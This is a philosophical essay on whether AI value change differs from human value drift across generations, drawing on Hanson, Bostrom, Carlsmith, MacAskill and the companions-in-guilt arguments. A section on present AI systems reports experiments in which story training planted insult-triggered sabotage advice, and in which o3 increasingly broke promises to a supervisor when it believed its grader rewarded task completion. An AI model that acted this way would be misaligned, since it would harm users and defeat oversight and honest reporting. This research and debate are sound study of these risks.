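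Bostrom answers people who may feel that some agents deserve the world because they are fitter by asking them to imagine a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good. This example defeats any argument from fitness alone, such as the one Verdon's principle suggests. It doesn't defeat Hanson's argument, because he values the winners as our descendants and expects them to be interesting.

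### From markets to a singleton

One remedy would be to stop anyone from creating agents that threaten eudaemonic life. Error-checking could prevent random mutations in uploads, but a dangerous character could also emerge when someone combines modules, gains a new ability, or grows up. Preventing every such case might take a completely static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

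So he proposes changing the fitness function, which determines how well each kind of agent reproduces. Laws and customs are part of it. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, so that these minds always had a niche in which they were the fittest.

An economist might answer that people who value conscious life can pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would protect it:

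- The more productive agents might rob the others, by force or by buying favourable laws. They would also reach the unclaimed resources of space first.
- Eudaemonic agents might change their own preferences over the ages, or have offspring who do not share them.
- The survival of such agents is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

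Hanson's case for secure property addresses only part of the first concern. The second concern is value drift in its plainest form, which could happen even if the law worked perfectly and every transfer of wealth were voluntary.

No single country could carry out the policy for long. A country that taxed efficiency would fall behind those that did not, and leaders who foresaw this might drop the tax before being overtaken. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no outside competitors. He considers whether a general war could end with some eudaemonic agents on the winning side, under permanent guarantees. But an alliance able to give such guarantees would also be a singleton, and forming one peacefully would avoid the destruction of war.

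The argument depends on how much living well weakens a society against its competitors. If the disadvantage is small, or if the strong cannot easily take what the weak hold, a society might protect its values for a very long time without ruling everyone else. Sotala accepts the danger but expects every attempt to prevent it to fail and humanity to vanish eventually.

### Whether good values can compete

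Carlsmith (2025) returns to the problem in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, where he distinguishes two kinds of loss. One is like an arms race, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could trust would help them all. In the other, harder case, bad values are themselves an advantage. But a person with good values can usually copy a paperclipper's strategy, gathering resources just as ruthlessly and differing only in how they use them at the end. This is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he takes from Christiano.

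His main counterexample is a "locust", a label he later regretted as insulting. A locust wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclipper would willingly sign a treaty against such waste, but a locust has no reason to, because it doesn't want the resources for anything else.

Carlsmith conceded that he had chosen the locust to make the assumption fail. He also listed more ordinary handicaps for good agents, who may refuse to lie, may have frail humans to protect, and may stop to think about whether they are causing suffering. Agents who do not care what their "mind children" will value have a further advantage, because they don't spend resources on preventing value drift. If that advantage is large enough, competition will favour people who tolerate drift, whether or not they are right to.

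Uncontrolled change in human values could be catastrophic even without misaligned AI. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He is sure that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but human values could survive this if AIs faithfully served human owners. The owners would still compete through their AIs, though, and those who cared most about growth might end up with most of the universe. Humans would then still control the future, but most of its value would be lost.

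Carlsmith is less certain than Bostrom that this future would be empty. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so they would be highly intelligent. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, they would be conscious too, and their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith has less hope for kindness to the weak, because competition does not obviously reward it. He compares the result to nature, which people have mixed feelings about. He still thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be bad enough to justify limiting it.

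A commenter on the transcript estimated an 80 per cent or so chance that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them with little effort. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The commenter argued that distances in space make attacks slow and resource-intensive, although the most efficient structures there might be easy targets. This is guesswork about a kind of war nobody has fought, but if it is right, a society could safely be decent without controlling everyone else, as long as it claimed its resources early and its own values did not drift.

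### Hanson's fear of too little selection

Hanson now warns about human value change as well, but he fears that selection has become too weak. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites two of his recent pieces on "cultural drift" and summarises him as arguing that the feedback which once favoured cultures good for human welfare has weakened, and that the harm could eventually be catastrophic, though not necessarily existential. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, his introduction to an interview with Hanson, Faggella describes a starker warning that humanity is losing the capacities that made past civilisations robust, and that without a radical change of course our world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

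The standard in that warning is adaptiveness, roughly whether a culture helps the people who hold it to survive and spread. A society that would horrify us can meet this standard if it lasts, while one that shares all our values fails if it dwindles away. This is consistent with most of what Hanson said before. He cared about the success of lineages and did not mind how strange they became, so he can tolerate descendants with alien values and still fear values that lead people to have few descendants.

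A radical change of course fits less well with Hanson's doubts about controlling what descendants care about, because it would require someone to influence what later generations value. He could reply that restoring competition between cultures is different from choosing which culture wins. But when a more adaptive culture replaces a less adaptive one, that is already competition, so he needs another reason to regret it, such as the suffering in a collapse or loyalty to his own side.

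He also can't object to Bostrom's outsourcers for lack of adaptiveness, because they would be extremely adaptive. To reject them, he would need his other stated condition, that future minds be about as content as most humans have been. In the past, minds that met one standard mostly met the other, but in the worlds Bostrom describes, minds could be adaptive without being content.

### Culture that no longer needs people

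Kulveit and colleagues explain why there used to be a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Ideas and customs could spread only through people, so a practice that badly damaged a community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. Many cruel customs still survived because they brought some offsetting benefit.

AI could remove the limit, because an ideology hostile to humans would no longer need living humans once AIs can create ideas, pass them on and act on them. In the milder of two cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes at the margin of a much larger machine culture. They compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but who have little influence over the states around them. They do not call this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would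 be less able to steer their culture, so harmful drift would speed up. In the extreme case, people cannot understand the culture around them and become a resource for rival ideologies. Both cases can happen even if each AI does what its users ask.

Kulveit and colleagues accept only part of the parity claim. They think human value drift can do terrible harm but has stayed within bounds because it depends on humans. Those bounds are wide enough to have allowed slavery for thousands of years, and they would not prevent our great-grandchildren from bringing it back.

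They judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, but they also note that culture shapes those wants. The modern Western ideal of individual freedom, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. A society could therefore score well because its culture had changed people's wants to match what it provides. They answer that we can still study how a culture affects human welfare. That is true, but it requires a view of welfare that does not simply change with people's wants.

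### Good futures that lose most of their value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further. They argue that humans could remain in charge, get nearly everything they want, and still lose most of the value the future could hold. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with hardly any suffering. Such a society might still treat digital minds as property, pursue a mistaken idea of wellbeing, or remain tiny when it could have filled galaxies. Its members might never notice, just as people in slave societies, sometimes even the enslaved, often did not see slavery as wrong.

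A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor then averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores just 0.034. These values are low because the model multiplies the factors. If it averaged them, the expected score would be 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication with examples. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one of happy drones engineered in great variety.

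They list drift as one of several dangers. Values could become detached from human values and end up worthless. But society could also freeze the values of the early twenty-first century and miss moral progress, or grow so anxious about moral error that it stifled freedom. Another essay in the series, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that good intentions might not be enough, because evolutionary pressures or false but catchy ideas could determine the outcome.

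They measure the loss against the best future humanity could achieve. On their definition, a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, since it implies that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble, and could call our descendants' drift a missed opportunity while keeping the word "catastrophe" for an AI that kills everyone. The descendants objection's conclusion is easier to accept in this form partly because it no longer means that the future would be bad.

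### Nobody has chosen the future yet

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether humanity has any control over its future to lose. Over the last ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow, or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had lasting influence.

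He suggests some clearer things to fear from AI. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or be unusually dissatisfied with the world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. Missing that chance is a loss only if the people who took control would choose something better than what would have happened anyway. A commenter proposed a stronger version, in which AI takes control one way or another and this is our first and last chance to shape the result.

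Garfinkel also doubts that changes in values have driven much of history. For example, people did not take up farming because they had come to prefer the hierarchy and disease that came with it. Their values changed largely because technology and the economy had changed. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did. Another commenter pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural accidents can matter a great deal, but thought they matter less over the longest periods. If he is right, controlling value drift requires controlling technology and economic life as well as teaching.

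In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people have failed to control the future because they die, cannot determine their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that stay loyal to their aims. He thinks this may soon change, because advanced AI could remove all three obstacles. For example, a government could have an AI enforce a constitution forever and keep copies of the original AI to check later versions against. He adds that constant change so far does not prove that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles.

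### The price of control

The technology that could stop value drift could also make a tyranny permanent. MacAskill notes that a dictator who could design new people would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, parents who could fix their children's beliefs might end moral progress, if such progress depends on each generation forming its own views. A government may need only temporary power to start with. If it were sure of ten years in office, it could use them to secure twenty more, and then use those twenty to secure forty.

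Carlsmith illustrates the danger of control with Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He warns that people who call for control tend to imagine an ideal version of it, and may get stagnation, incompetence or totalitarian rule. Kulveit and colleagues see a related risk in asking governments to protect culture from harmful change, because a state that decides what people may say and hear gains power over how they see the world, including the state itself.

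Hanson had made a similar complaint about MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. The book proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then perhaps spend centuries working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. It accepted that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argued that competition might eventually make values converge, but that a central power strong enough to restrain competition would probably make them converge much faster. He also doubted that deliberation had ever changed values much.

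The 2025 essay takes concentrated power far more seriously than Hanson thought the book did, but it does not explain who could safely hold competition back during a long reflection. The practical proposals in MacAskill's collected series, *Better Futures*, include AI rights, rules for settling space, better collective decision-making, and AI that helps people deliberate. None of these obviously needs a world ruler, but they may be too weak to stop the kind of selection Bostrom fears.

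Bostrom tried to limit the drawbacks of control by asking for as little of it as possible. His singleton could be a democratic world government, or even a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. It could leave most of life unregulated, allow experiments, and intervene only when a development threatened its basic rules. He conceded that a singleton might instead make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and so left open whether anyone should promote one now.

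In a note he suggested a gentler option, a "safety pact" for people who want to alter their own minds. You would authorise someone you trust, perhaps a copy of yourself, to undo the change if the result was one you would not have approved of beforehand. This would protect people from accidents without involving a government. But if a ten-year-old wrote the pact, the overseer might well have to undo the effects of puberty. To leave room for moral progress, the overseer would have to ask what the earlier self would endorse on reflection, and would need a great deal of wisdom to answer.

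A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed banning locusts and letting everyone else value what they like. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a narrow range of values had to be stopped. But he thought selection would gradually push towards locusts, as agents who first wanted power for some purpose came to want it for its own sake. Somebody would have to keep deciding when an ambitious society had gone too far.

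Even a perfectly enforced ban of this kind would permit most human drift. It would not affect great-grandchildren who owned slaves and had no interest in music, because they would not be locusts. Preventing such descendants would require control over what ordinary people teach their children, which is far more control than is needed to stop a few agents from devouring the galaxy.

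## The case that AI values differ in kind from human drift

People who deny parity doubt Bostrom's view that competition could turn human values into almost anything, at least while humans keep their present brains. Every generation so far has felt hunger, pain, fear and affection before learning any doctrine, and has spent years as helpless children in the care of adults with the same feelings. A culture can teach such people to despise outsiders or to starve themselves for a god, but it would have much more trouble teaching them to want nothing except paperclips.

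An AI does not get this inheritance automatically. Its goals depend on its design and training, so they could start anywhere in the space of possible minds, which is vastly larger than the region humans occupy. On this view, human values drift within a small region, while building an AI means choosing a new starting point that may be far outside it. A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson Comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* answered Hanson with a stock line from the rationalist community: "You have no idea how BIG mindspace is."

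The size of the space proves little by itself, because developers don't pick minds at random. Aaronson told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he did not know how to weight all the possible values, and that what matters is which values the AIs we are likely to create will have. Someone who denies parity therefore needs a second premise, that the methods developers actually use will often produce AIs with values outside the human range. Another commenter on Bensinger's post suggested that this might happen because early versions of an invention have to be simple, and a single narrow goal takes less code. That reason is weaker for today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

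### Why a weapon is not a child

Bensinger replied to Hanson that one could just as well call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child. These comparisons are a little weak, since a nuclear weapon has no values and a virus learns nothing from us. Hanson expects AIs to have values and to learn many of them from people, so he has at least tried to show the resemblance Bensinger asks for.

Bensinger's second point is harder to answer. Even if we could build AIs that closely resemble descendants, we could presumably also build AIs that do not, which is a choice parents don't have. Someone would then have to explain why we should prefer the first kind. He gives sentience as an example. It would be wrong to mistreat a sentient AI once it existed, but that is no reason to create one if a non-sentient AI would do.

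Bensinger also replies to the charge of brainwashing. If one approach to AI would produce a system friendly to humans and another would produce an unfriendly one, critics could accuse whoever chose either approach of brainwashing the AI, or of cruelly preventing the other AI from existing. He expects the unfriendly approach to be much easier, but he denies that taking the easy way, or refusing to look, makes a moral difference.

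This is close to Carlsmith's example of the boulder and the two buttons. Carlsmith admits in a note that the example is a poor fit for today's training, which does not look like creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. Bensinger's argument also applies to children, since parents who raise a child kindly are not brainwashing it any more than parents who raise it cruelly. So it is a good defence against the charge of tyranny, but someone who accepts parity could use it too.

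### What humans have in common

Grace asked Hanson whether human values had changed that much. She suggested that the values that change are mostly instrumental, held for the sake of something else, and that core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have hardly changed. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace said she feared a change to AIs that only want profit, and he answered that people already want profit. She thought people really want others to like them. Hanson expected AIs to want that too, for similar reasons, and said that nobody knows which of these goals is the means and which is the end. For example, we might want friends in order to have sex, or want sex in order to impress our friends. Grace agreed that people often can't tell.

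Hanson's doubt also weakens his own case, because if we cannot tell which of our values are fundamental, we cannot tell whether the fundamental ones have changed. He lists gender, work, religion and fashion among the things that have changed, and Grace could call most of these instrumental. But she has to say in advance which values belong to the stable core. Otherwise she could call any value instrumental once history showed that it had changed, and nothing could count against her claim. Enjoyment is a fair candidate for the core, because although many cultures have ranked duty above pleasure, it would be surprising to find a people who enjoyed nothing.

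Mowshowitz thought the stability came from biology. Hanson asked whether Mowshowitz, who was content with most past civilisations, should also expect most random futures to be good. Mowshowitz answered that his contentment depended on specific features of biological humans. One is slack. We happen to enjoy spending our surplus on things with no obvious use, and some of what looks like waste is how we learn. Hanson said that work requires a lot of play, because workers have to experiment and explore. If he is right, AIs will also need something like play, but they won't necessarily enjoy it.

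Hanson then offered a more careful version of Mowshowitz's partiality, which Mowshowitz accepted. In this version, the line between humans and AIs matters because it goes together with other differences Mowshowitz cares about. He said he would be very confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to. This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, because he applies one standard to both groups and expects only the AIs to fail it. But he must then relax if AIs turn out to resemble us, and worry about humans who redesign their own emotions.

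Aaronson put more weight on gradualness. He thought people could accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even though the future would eventually be very different. An abrupt takeover would worry him much more, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. He compared gradual change to his own life. He has little in common with himself at two, but he can identify with himself at thirty, who could identify with himself at twenty, and so on back. Hanson answered that AI will also change continuously, with each version only slightly different from the last. Aaronson said people worry about self-improving AI because it seems to introduce a break in that continuity.

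### What else each difference would condemn or excuse

Even a real difference between AIs and descendants can be a bad reason for alarm. We can test it by asking what else we would have to condemn, and what we would have to excuse, if we accepted it as a reason.

A rule against silicon minds would exclude an emulation of your mother's brain that remembers and loves you, but it would allow a mind grown from living cells that cares only about making paperclips.

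Mowshowitz objected that AIs will never have our genes. If genes determine who counts as our heir, great-grandchildren who own slaves qualify, but an emulation of your mother's brain does not. Hanson replied that AIs could inherit our memes and some of our key choices, such as democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz said that we don't know how to pass these on. Even if we did, an AI trained on human culture that cared only about making paperclips would count as family too. Ancestry is some evidence of what a successor will value, but it is much better to examine the successor's values directly.

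The best version of the argument from starting points comes from Hanson himself. Aaronson had supposed that Plato would come to find the present ordinary after living in it for a decade. Hanson suggested dividing the space of minds into two regions. Minds that start in one region converge as they share experiences, and minds that start in the other drift at random. If humans start in the first region and AIs in the second, their values differ in kind. By this test, ems pass because they begin as human minds, and the paperclipper fails. We would also have reason to suspect people born with very little empathy, though we can still judge them by what they do. Hanson thought that AIs would at first be on the same path as us.

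An objection based on speed would also apply to our descendants, if Hanson is right that growth will soon be fifty times faster. And it would excuse losing almost everything we value, as long as the loss was slow. If each generation kept 99 per cent of what the last one valued, and nothing lost ever came back, half would be gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, and 99 per cent after about 460 generations. Nobody would have noticed a break. Speed matters because people need time to notice and correct mistakes, which is a reason to slow down any large change, in humans or machines.

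If we judged successors only by Grace's concern about experience, we would reject Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, although they descend from people, and accept a civilisation that felt a great deal and enjoyed cruelty. Consciousness can therefore be only one condition among several. Developers also have reasons both for and against building conscious AI. We should want an AI that will inherit the future to be conscious, but we avoid the risk of mistreating an AI that does our accounts if it is unconscious. Developers might sensibly build unconscious AI as tools, only for it to end up inheriting the future.

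Human conquerors break a rule against killing the older generation, just as AIs that killed us would. Our own ancestors broke it too. Aaronson mentions an earlier human species that *Homo sapiens* interbred with a little but mostly wiped out. A paperclipper that waited until the last human had died in comfort would not break the rule. How likely AIs are to kill us depends on power and incentives as well as values. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that AIs would not naturally unite against humans, just as clever people do not unite against everyone else, even though the clever people might win. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned.

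If Hanson is right that reflection explains little of past value change, then requiring values to change through reflection would rule out much of it, including many changes we are glad of. The requirement also wouldn't exclude an AI that values only making paperclips, since it could reflect flawlessly on its goal and conclude that it should make more of them. To exclude it, we have to require that reflection start from values like ours, which makes the starting values decisive again.

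In the table, "yes" means that the difference, taken alone, would count against that successor.

| Proposed difference | Distant human descendants | Ems | AI trained on human culture | Paperclipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not made of flesh | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Not of our ancestry | No | Only if genes decide | Only if genes decide | Yes, unless learning from us counts |
| Starts outside the human region | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
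| Changes too fast | If growth speeds up | Probably | Probably | Depends on how it arose |
| Not conscious | No | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kills the older generation | Depends on conduct | Depends on conduct | Depends on conduct | Yes, in the usual story |
| Changes without reflection | Mostly yes | Probably | Unknown | Depends on whose reflection counts |

The starting point comes closest to giving the verdicts that people who deny parity want. But it protects unmodified humans and newly made ems much better than it protects their remote descendants, who may have rebuilt the brains that kept human values together. Hanson also complained to Aaronson that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets the strangest AIs of the far future against present-day humans. A fair comparison would use AIs and humans from the same date. For the near future, the main uncertainty is in the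 fourth column, which depends on whether AI trained on human data gets human-like values.

### Evidence from present AI systems

Hanson is optimistic partly because of how he thinks young people acquire values. He told Grace that we put them in situations that press them to act as if they had our values, and that they eventually acquire those values. He asked why the same would not happen with AIs.

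One recent set of experiments supports him on inheritance. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave language models extra training on short synthetic stories about people. In the main experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult with friendly but subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

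In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which characters gave good help with spreadsheets. The characters never said they disliked the work, but their body language suggested it. After training, the model became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone. The researchers also found that assistants took up traits more readily from characters who resembled them, such as helpful characters rather than dismissive ones.

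This looks much like a child picking up an unspoken attitude from an adult it resembles. It makes Hanson's forecast more plausible, since AIs seem able to absorb human preferences that nobody explicitly taught them. It is also a little alarming, because stories making up less than 2 per cent of the set were enough to produce an AI that commits sabotage under certain conditions. Spite is a very human trait, so an AI can inherit its values from people and still get the wrong ones. It may also be much easier to redirect than a person with a settled character.

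A large survey gives a rough idea of how closely the values of language models resemble those of people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They placed the models and people in a space with ten dimensions, one for each basic value in a standard psychological theory, such as power, security and benevolence. The average distance between people was 0.527, while the closed models they tabulated were 0.984 from the human average and the open ones 0.752.

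Those averages support those who deny parity, but the models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from it. That is closer than the centre of the rarest of five human types, which was 0.691 away and accounts for about a tenth of respondents. Zhang and colleagues describe the models both as at the edge of human values and as outside them, and the figures give some support to each description. Eleven of 21 representative models also gave less varied answers than the people of any country. This is a problem for Hanson's hope of a diverse future, at least if a few models supply most of the AIs. Still, a questionnaire records only answers, and a model might answer like a person for reasons no person has.

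The evidence hardest to reconcile with Hanson's theory of upbringing comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that pursues its developers' goals can be hard to tell apart from one that pursues the grader's approval, because both behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool,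 but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. More training made the model's honesty depend far more on what it thought would earn reward. Tests of trivial coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

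On Hanson's theory, practice at acting well should eventually produce good values. Here it seems to have made the models better at recognizing who was grading them. People also try to please their examiners, but most keep some scruples when no examiner is present. The result is limited because it comes from a single run of one model family, without the safety training that developers normally add, and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

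None of these experiments tracked values over a long period. They tested systems that human developers had recently trained, largely on human writing, to serve human customers. Hanson and his critics disagree most about a later time, when AIs do most of the work and train their own successors. Zhang and colleagues found that value profiles shifted between releases of the same model family, so AI values already change much faster than human generations do. But developers caused those shifts, so the shifts provide little evidence about what competition among AIs would favour. There is also no human record for comparison, because nobody has yet observed people who could edit their own emotions.

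Good results today would not settle the matter, because in Hanson's picture of two regions, a mind that will converge with ours and one that will diverge could give the same answers at first, especially while both still depend on human customers.

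## When does proving too much refute an argument?

People can judge whether the descendants objection and the any-successor objection are good arguments without agreeing about what AIs will value. Both use reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a set of claims by deriving an absurdity from it. Critics say an argument proves too much when the same reasoning would equally support an absurd conclusion. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* quotes a maxim from an 1879 philosophy textbook, "he that proves too much, proves nothing". The maxim is too strong, because an argument that fails in a sweeping form may succeed in a narrower one.

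### The perfect island

The classic case is about a proof of God's existence that Anselm of Canterbury published in 1078. It runs roughly as follows:

- God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived.
- Even a fool who denies that God exists understands this phrase, so God exists at least in the fool's mind.
- It is greater to exist in reality than in the mind alone.
- If God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, namely a God who also existed in reality.
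- Nothing greater than God can be conceived, so God exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered in *Gaunilo’s Reply on Behalf of the Fool* by describing a Lost Island richer than any inhabited land. Someone could argue that the island exists in our minds because we understand the description, and that it must also exist in reality because otherwise any real land would be more excellent. Gaunilo said he would not know which of them was the greater fool, himself for agreeing or the other man for thinking he had proved anything.

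Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, compares Anselm's argument for God with Gaunilo's for the island and finds no difference in their logic. Unless some premise is true of God and false of the island, Anselm's proof must fail if Gaunilo's does. But the island argument doesn't show where Anselm's proof fails. Gaunilo separately suggested that understanding the words "greater than everything else" is not enough to put such a being in the mind. Kant blamed the assumption that existence is a real property of things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Bertrand Russell remarked that it is much easier to be persuaded that such proofs are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

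The descendants objection has the same limitation. It shows that Alarm, Parity and Acceptance cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Hanson replaces "AI" with "descendants" in a warning about machines, which is a modern version of the island argument. Even if the altered passage is absurd, that could be because the original warning was wrong or because descendants differ from AIs.

Anselm claimed a difference of this kind. In his answer, which appears with Gaunilo's text in *In Behalf of the Fool*, he promised to give the lost island, "not to be lost again", to anyone who found something else that fitted his reasoning. He argued that we can conceive of anything that has a beginning or parts as not existing. This applies to an island, which has both, but not to God, who he thought has neither.

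That is a principled restriction, since the point about parts and beginnings isn't specific to islands. But neither appears in the original proof, so Anselm was offering a new proof that needed its own defence. Similarly, people who answer Hanson by saying they fear only values that start outside the human range have replaced Alarm with a narrower claim.

According to Mizrahi, a critic who says an argument "proves too much" might mean that a premise is false, that the logic is invalid, or that the argument supports its conclusion less than it seemed to. The logic of the descendants objection is sound, so a critic who wants to refute Alarm has to mean that Alarm is a false premise. The charge that the argument is inconclusive is milder and easier to defend. Our grandchildren's values will also differ from ours, so a difference in values is by itself a poor reason to panic about AI. Someone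 alarmed about AI can admit this and give better reasons.

### Companions in guilt

Moral philosophers have studied such arguments closely because of a dispute about whether morality is an illusion. In 1977 J. L. Mackie defended the moral error theory, which holds that people try to state facts when they make moral judgments, but there are no moral facts. He advised his opponents to look for "companions in guilt". A companions-in-guilt argument shows that an objection to one thing applies equally to another that we are unwilling to give up.

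Cowie and Rowland give a toy example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the strategy. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. Scientists put the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years and some religious believers put it at about 6,000, but nobody concludes from this disagreement that the Earth has no age.

The serious version is about reasons. Many error theorists say that morality requires reasons that apply to us whatever we want, and that no such reasons exist. Their opponents reply that reasons for belief also apply to us whatever we want. Dinosaur bones give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once lived, including people who would rather not believe it. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (Cowie 2015) divides the reply into two premises. The first, the parity premise, is that if no reasons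 for action apply to us whatever we want, no reasons for belief do either. The second is that some reasons for belief do apply in this way.

Rach Cosker-Rowland, the Rowland of that opening chapter, defends the second premise in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*. Knowledge requires justification, and justification requires a reason to believe, so if there were no reasons for belief, nobody would know anything. But anyone who believes that thought exists surely knows that it does.

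In the descendants objection, the charge against AIs is that their values are alien, and the companions are our descendants, whom we are unwilling to condemn for the same reason. Both standard replies from the ethical debate have counterparts here.

One reply denies parity. Jonas Olson argues that reasons for belief, unlike moral reasons, reduce to something harmless, such as the norms of a role or the function of belief. Cosker-Rowland tests a related proposal, that reasons for belief depend on our desires, by imagining Ella, who desires only peace of mind. If the proposal were right, excellent evidence that her father has cancer would give her no reason to believe it, but most of us think it would give her some reason. Mowshowitz and Bensinger likewise deny parity between human value drift and AI value change.

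The other reply accepts that the companion is guilty too. Bart Streumer applies the error theory to reasons for belief as well as moral reasons. Nesov and Bostrom similarly accept the charge against human drift. As Cowie and Rowland observe, someone who is surer of the accusation than of the companion's innocence can reverse any companions-in-guilt argument.

The any-successor objection holds that if human value drift is acceptable, parity makes even paperclip-maximizing AIs acceptable, whereas the opposite worry is that parity condemns human drift along with AI value change. Most people who tolerate human drift avoid the objection's conclusion by tolerating only some drift or by limiting how far the parity applies.

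### Excusing the companion

In *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, Zhou and Borchert (2023) discuss a less obvious reply that Cowie made in 2014. He granted that reasons for belief are as suspicious as moral reasons, but argued that we have to keep them because denying them is self-defeating, while denying moral reasons is not.

Zhou and Borchert answer with a story about Alice, who rejects ghosts and ghouls because she thinks spooky things do not exist. Scientists later show that ghosts exist. Alice accepts this but still rejects ghouls for the same reason as before. She needs a new reason, because ghosts are spooky and she now believes in them.

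The corresponding reply about drift is that our descendants' values may cause as great a loss as an AI's, but that we should not prevent the human loss because doing so would take a tyranny. Alice's principle allowed no exceptions, so a single ghost refuted it. Her mistake is easier to avoid here, because values far from ours can make the future worse in every case even if other considerations sometimes outweigh that harm. Similarly, a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment and still think the disease is harmful.

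On this view, someone can accept that human drift and AI value change are equally bad and still treat them differently. The descendants objection would then refute only a version of Alarm on which equally bad changes require the same response. But the reason for tolerating human drift must not apply to AI as well. If preventing AI value change also required a tyranny, we would have to tolerate both to be consistent.

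### Why we are unwilling to condemn our descendants

Cowie's 2015 paper presents the error theorist's opponents with a dilemma. Suppose a station's departure board shows that your train leaves at 08.25. An error theorist can agree that the board is evidence of this while denying that it gives you a reason to believe it that binds you whatever you want. Error theorists lose little by giving up such reasons as long as they can keep the evidence. The opponents could reply that reasons for belief simply are evidence, which nobody can give up. But evidence is one fact making another more probable, and moral reasons are not like that, so the parity between moral reasons and reasons for belief fails.

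The descendants objection faces a similar dilemma. We are unwilling to condemn our descendants largely because we imagine them as people like our children, who will love their friends, grieve for their dead and laugh at some of the same things we do. These traits distinguish them from a paperclipper. If they had rebuilt their minds until none of these traits remained, parity would be much more plausible, but condemning their values would no longer seem absurd. Many people could calmly describe the inhabitants of the galaxy in a million years as a catastrophe, even if they would be horrified to hear the same said of their grandchildren.

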